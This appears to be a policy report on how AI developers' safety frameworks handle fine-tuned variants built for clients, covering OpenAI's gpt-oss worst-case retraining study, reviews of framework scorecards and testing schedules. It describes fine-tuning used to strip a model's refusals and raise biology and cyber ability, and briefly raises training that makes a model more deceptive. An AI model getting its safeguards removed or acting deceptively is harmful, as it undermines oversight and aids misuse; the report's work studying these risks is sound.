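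Fine-tuning can make models much more useful. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, training on science questions raised accuracy by 26 to 54 points across the four models. Part of this gain may come from learning the expected answer format, and school or university science is very different from weapons development. Even so, a developer would be unwise to assume that fine-tuning leaves a model's capabilities unchanged.

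In 2025, before releasing the weights of its open model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI directly measured how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it, since anyone would be able to download and retrain it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first trained the model to stop refusing. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity and gave them tools such as a web browser. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Steven Adler had wanted OpenAI to keep doing this kind of task-specific testing.

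The model's refusals were easy to remove. Afterwards, it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. On one test of biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version with full biology training scored above the expert baseline.

The gain in capability was smaller. The biology version improved substantially on several tests, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the lost refusals and the web browser. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though its training had targeted that skill. Cybersecurity training raised the model's score on professional-level hacking challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing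 time badly or struggling with tools, which practice at hacking did little to fix.

Overall, the retrained versions scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its High threshold. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and roughly matched it on average in SecureBio's tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area, even with this training.

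One expensive experiment like this could support applying the original model's risk assessment to many variants whose training is milder than the training tested. It would also give a developer better grounds for an exemption like the one in OpenAI's footnote 6.

However, the experiment may have underestimated what training could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, that their tools were simple, and that further pretraining might have added more knowledge. Some evidence counts against this last possibility. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's original training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced in the same way. This suggests that adding public biology texts back would not have easily improved the model. It is much weaker evidence about whether training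 on a drug company's unpublished experiments from the past ten years would improve it.

METR reviewed the method while OpenAI was developing it and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. One was to publish refusal rates and to distinguish failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability. OpenAI responded by including results for a version changed only so that it no longer refused, which makes it much easier to see how much the biology training added. OpenAI also added training material closer to the laboratory-protocol test, where earlier models had fallen short of experts.

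METR considered five of the six urgent recommendations implemented. The exception was its request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance but did not share them. Outsiders therefore know that the retrained model was generally weaker than o3, but not how close either model was to High. Anyone deciding whether the finding also applies to a variant needs to know that margin.

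The review had limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. OpenAI asked METR to remove one reference to a confidential draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change. METR examined the method but did not judge whether releasing the model was wise, and it was not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. One case outside the threat model, METR says, would be a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights. Our drug company would keep its model private, but its retraining could be just as extensive.

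The gpt-oss experiment tested what happens when someone tries to make a model dangerous. OpenAI also reported a 9-point gain for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on one laboratory test, which suggests that a developer can raise a dangerous capability while training a model for a legitimate purpose.

### From public experiments to private clients

Most of these experiments used small or open models and public data. Many also trained a small add-on instead of changing the original weights, which takes less compute. Client programmes are more likely to involve large closed models, private data and more extensive training.

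The experiments may overstate the risk of losing refusals, because a developer's own staff can add safety examples to the data, test the result and retrain the model if it fails. GPT-4o-mini's results suggest that such precautions can work. Keeping a model closed isn't enough to preserve refusals, though, since Qi and colleagues also used OpenAI's service in 2023 and found a large loss of them. A custom model like Claude Gov is also harder to assess, because the client wants some refusals removed.

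The experiments may understate the capability risk, because none of them used a client's private data. The gpt-oss experiment also started with a model below High, unlike OpenAI's current leading models, and tested whether training could raise it to High. That provides little information about whether training can raise a High model to Critical.

Stronger parent models might gain less from further training because they have less left to learn. Vishnubhotla and colleagues generally saw smaller gains in their 8-billion-parameter models than in their smaller ones. But their tasks were fairly easy, so the larger models may have been closer to a perfect score. On a difficult test with unpublished data, a strong parent might gain more than a weak one. A developer could check this for a particular client by testing the model before and after training, with refusals removed both times.

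### Three variants and three testing schedules

The parent model from the start of this section scores 60 on dangerous chemistry without its refusals, and the capability threshold in this example is 70. Three clients order variants, whose further training adds 1, 6 and 12 points. The variants therefore score 61, 66 and 72, and only the last one crosses the threshold. The table compares three rules for deciding when to test, assuming for now that the tests are perfectly accurate.

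| Variant's true score | Test every variant before delivery | Test only if the expected gain is at least 10 points | Test all variants in use every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | Cleared before delivery | Untested if the forecast is right | Cleared after delivery, if still in use |
| 66 | Cleared, but only 4 points below the threshold | Untested if the forecast is right | Cleared after delivery, if still in use |
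| 72 | Caught before delivery | Caught only if staff forecast the large gain | Caught up to six months late, if still in use |

Testing every variant identifies the dangerous one before the client receives it. It also shows that the second variant is close to the threshold, which the developer would want to know before training it again.

Testing only where staff expect a large gain is cheaper, but if they predict a 4-point gain for the third client and the actual gain is 12, they will unknowingly deliver a model above the threshold.

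This rule can fail even when every forecast is correct. Suppose the second client returns with similar data and gains another 6 points. Its variant has then gone from 60 to 66 to 72, but neither round of training reached the 10-point trigger. The developer can fix this by adding up the expected gains since the last test. The second round would then bring the total to 12 points and trigger an evaluation.

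If tests happen every six months and deliveries are spread evenly between them, the dangerous variant will be in use for an average of three months before its first test. A client with a four-month project has a one-in-three chance of finishing before any test.

Real tests are also noisy. If scores were normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 3 points, the variant with a true score of 72 would score below 70 about a quarter of the time, so even testing every variant would sometimes clear it.

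A short screening test would reduce this risk if the developer then fully assessed every variant that scored 65 or more. With the same amount of noise, the short test would miss the dangerous variant about 1% of the time. The 66-point variant would get a full assessment about 63% of the time, and the 61-point variant about 9%. The developer would run fewer than two full assessments on average, instead of three.

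## What outside reviewers of the frameworks found

Outside reviewers have scored, graded and compared the frameworks in detail, but very few reviewers discuss customized client versions. Steven Adler comes closest to doing so with his complaint that OpenAI had dropped its promise to test fine-tuned versions. The other reviews are about general models, so we have to infer from them how the frameworks would handle a model built for one client.

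### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One or two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The final score is a weighted average.

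Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

These scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks. OpenAI would get no credit for retesting GPT-Rosalind-5.5, because it reported those tests in a system card rather than in its framework. A company can also score well for a promise it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

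None of the 65 criteria is about client variants. The closest is whether a company monitors changes in risk outside the model, and one of its examples is a change in "the population the AI is deployed to". Only Google DeepMind and Meta scored above 10% on this criterion, both for reasons unrelated to their clients. Google DeepMind got credit for considering its own progress in speeding up AI research, and Meta for noting that cost may become less of a barrier to misuse.

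Four other criteria are indirectly relevant to variants. They cover how often a company re-evaluates its models, how it accounts for capability gains after training, whether outsiders vet its test methods, and whether outsiders repeat its tests.

| Company | Overall | Evaluation frequency | Post-training gains | Outside vetting | Outside replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 100% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
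| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 75% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

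Anthropic's score of 100% for evaluation frequency is out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of its policy, which set evaluation intervals by both time and computing power. Anthropic has since dropped those triggers.

OpenAI's 0% on the same criterion is also misleading for our purposes. METR counts OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the nine companies with provisions on the timing or frequency of evaluations, but all three score 0% here, probably because METR counts any such provision, while Stelling and colleagues look for a regular schedule. Naver gets 90% for evaluating every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. OpenAI re-assesses a model when its deployment changes significantly, which is more likely to catch a client variant before delivery, so a client might reasonably prefer OpenAI's policy.

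The criterion on post-training gains is the most useful of the four for client variants. Microsoft scores 50% partly because it commits to re-evaluating models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. A company can score higher by setting a justified safety margin for gains that come after the evaluation. Suppose the capability threshold is 70, and a developer has shown by experiment that client training adds at most 8 points. If the parent model scores below 62, its finding could then safely apply to its client variants. No company scored above 50% on this criterion, so developers are probably estimating such gains case by case.

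Outside checks are weak too. No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet its test methods, and all twelve scored 0% for letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. These checks would be especially valuable for a client variant, because it has no public users who might notice a problem.

A company's overall score is a very poor guide to how it treats variants. By our calculation from the published weights, the four criteria in the table make up 3.5% of the total. Post-training gains account for only 0.75%, so a company could ignore fine-tuning completely and lose less than one point.

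METR's comparison has a similar gap. The nine shared elements it covers include capability thresholds, security and accountability, but not which versions of a model a framework applies to.

### What OpenAI's framework requires and what it allows

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) looked at how much freedom OpenAI's policy leaves to the people who carry it out. They used affordance theory, originally a way to study how objects make some actions easier than others. For example, a speed bump encourages drivers to slow down, while a locked gate stops them.

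Coggins and colleagues labeled each passage according to whether it requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action. People can work around everything except a demand or a refusal. The labels also depend on who is acting, so the researchers considered OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee separately. They also examined the conditions for action, such as whether people notice that they should act, are able to, and have the institution's support.

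Outside reviewers found that OpenAI requests evaluations for a small minority of AI risks and demands none. This is less damning than it sounds, because the reviewers treat the framework as "nothing more than a PDF file" that cannot force anyone to act, and by that standard no voluntary policy could demand an evaluation. Labels such as "requests" and "demands" are more useful for working out who could stop a bad decision.

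Coggins and colleagues do not analyse OpenAI's clause on updated models, but we can apply their method to it. The clause covers incremental updates with unexpectedly significant increases in capability. Suppose OpenAI has trained our drug company's variant on another year of notebooks and plans to deliver the update on Friday:

- **The project team:** The clause requests an assessment if the gain is unexpectedly large. It does not request a test to find out how large the gain is.
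- **The Safety Advisory Group:** OpenAI asks the group to decide unclear cases, but also to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That discourages it from delaying the delivery for a full assessment.
- **OpenAI's leadership:** The framework allows leaders to deliver the update without the group's participation, and refuses the group any power to block them.
- **The board's committee:** The framework requests oversight, and the board can reverse a decision. But the committee would first have to learn about an update for one client.

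Testing the update depends on someone noticing the gain, evaluators being free that week, and staff feeling able to keep a paying client waiting. If any of these conditions fails, the update could go out untested without anyone clearly breaking the rules.

Under this method, even a promise to run a short test before every such delivery would count only as a request. But an auditor could easily check whether the test took place, while checking compliance with a clause that depends on what staff expected is much harder.

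### The Future of Life Institute's fine-tuning indicator

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using a panel of seven experts. The institute lists one indicator, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", under current harms, alongside watermarking and user privacy, rather than under safety frameworks.

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), also includes the indicator. The table shows what the institute recorded for each company in that edition, so it describes the models of late 2025.

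| Company | Weights of its leading model | What outsiders could fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protected | Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud, with safety mitigations |
| OpenAI | Protected | Three GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini through its own service; the released gpt-oss models |
| Google DeepMind | Protected | Five Gemini models through Google's cloud, including 2.5 Pro, with safety mitigations; the released Gemma models |
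| Meta | Released | Llama 4 Maverick |
| xAI | Protected | The released Grok 1 |
| DeepSeek | Released | Its leading models |
| Z.ai | Released | GLM-4.6 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Protected | The released Qwen3 models |

None of the released models had tamper-resistant safeguards, which are designed to survive further training. Among the companies that kept their leading models' weights private, Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for an older, smaller model, while Google let customers tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that represents the company in the index.

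These entries cover what customers and strangers can do to a model, but not what a developer's own staff build for a client. Anthropic's entry mentions only Claude 3 Haiku, although the company had announced Claude Gov months before this edition. OpenAI's entry leaves out GPT-4b micro. A developer could therefore do well on this indicator by closing its fine-tuning service, as OpenAI is now doing, while building more client variants than before.

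### Reviews of government and internal use

In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute added an indicator on military use, which is more relevant to government variants. The panel criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school, and the index recommends stronger safeguards for military use. According to the institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the company's system had been used in one such strike, but maintained that the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

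This criticism is about how the military uses Anthropic's models. A developer could respond to it without retesting anything, for example by negotiating a stricter contract. But it suggests that a developer may know little about what happens to a model after delivery.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the broader criticism that frameworks "vary substantially in scope, thresholds, and enforceability". It also notes that they give less emphasis to some prominent risks, such as unlawful surveillance. This matters more for a model built for an intelligence agency than for a tutoring model. Outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks are still limited, partly because there are no standardized audits.

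*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) is about models that companies use themselves. Lawmakers based their rules on product safety, where oversight begins when a product reaches the market, so a powerful model that stays inside the company gets little scrutiny. The paper proposes applying the same requirements to internal models as to comparable external ones.

The argument applies only partly to client variants. A variant leaves the company, so California law generally treats delivering it as a deployment. But few people can see either client variants or internal models. The paper's remedy would still be a sensible principle for variants, since one as capable as a public model could be just as dangerous if stolen.

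Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data or making it unlearn specific facts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that these measures can fail if someone adds dual-use knowledge (which has both peaceful and harmful uses) during fine-tuning, as a biotechnology client might with its own data.

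No 2026 review found so far by an institute, an academic or a former employee identifies client variants as a gap in the frameworks. One may exist, but the argument that these variants are a gap is currently based on the frameworks' wording and on these broader criticisms.

### Leaving room for judgement

Developers can reply that frameworks are supposed to leave room for judgement. Stelling and colleagues take this defence seriously. They distinguish between frameworks that help a company learn to manage risk and frameworks that let outsiders hold it to account. Flexible wording suits the first kind, especially while nobody knows which practices will work. They also cite the concern that rigid commitments can distort risk assessments.

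This defence works fairly well for misuse by a client's own staff. A hospital, a drug company and a spy agency have different insiders and monitor them differently, so no single rule would fit all three. Someone has to review each client's arrangements and decide, but that person should not also be responsible for the sale. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the power of OpenAI's leadership to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

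Frameworks need less flexibility about theft, because computer security already has established standards. Stelling and colleagues found that the highest company score was 74% on security measures and 40% on safeguards against misuse. A developer could decide in advance what security a client must have before receiving a copy of a model's weights.

The median score for safeguards against loss of control was only 6%. The science of testing for misbehaviour by the model itself is so immature that people will have to use judgement to interpret the results. That is a poor reason to skip the tests, because staff are also least able to guess how training has changed a model in this area.

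### Saving experts' time

Another reply is that testing every variant would waste scarce expert time on trivial changes. This is a good argument against fully assessing each one. OpenAI's framework already pairs automated evaluations with periodic "deeper dives" to check that the automated tests work.

Examining the client might be a better use of time for preventing insider misuse. If the training only changed the model's tone, checking who has access to the model and who reads the logs would probably reduce the risk more than another capability test. Examining the client might also be better for preventing theft, since one good security review could cover every model the client runs on the same machines. Training that adds dangerous knowledge is an exception, because the developer then needs to know how much more valuable the model has become to a thief.

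The argument is weakest for changes in the model's behaviour, because Qi and colleagues' results show that staff can't tell from the data's subject alone whether a change is trivial. Short automated tests would let the experts focus on the variants with surprising results.

### Trusting vetted clients

Developers can also argue that vetted clients are less likely to misuse a model, which is clearly true compared with the general public. Suppose one person in 10,000 would try to use a model for something terrible in a given year. Among a million public users, we would expect 100 people to try. At a client with 500 users, the chance that anyone would try is about 5%, and good vetting would lower it further.

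However, an insider at a biotechnology company may have laboratory skills, access to equipment and a model that rarely refuses. An attempt by that person could be much more likely to succeed than one by a random member of the public. Vetting the company also reveals little about its individual employees or future hires. The developer needs to know what the variant can do before deciding how closely the client should watch its staff.

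Vetting does even less to prevent theft, because it screens only those who apply for access. If a client holds its own copy of the weights, thieves have another place to steal them from. Anthropic's check of a client's security addresses this risk better than any check of the client's intentions.

Vetting users also can't prevent the model from misbehaving. Experienced staff may notice an obvious problem sooner than the public would, but they could easily miss a subtle one, especially if training has made the model more deceptive.
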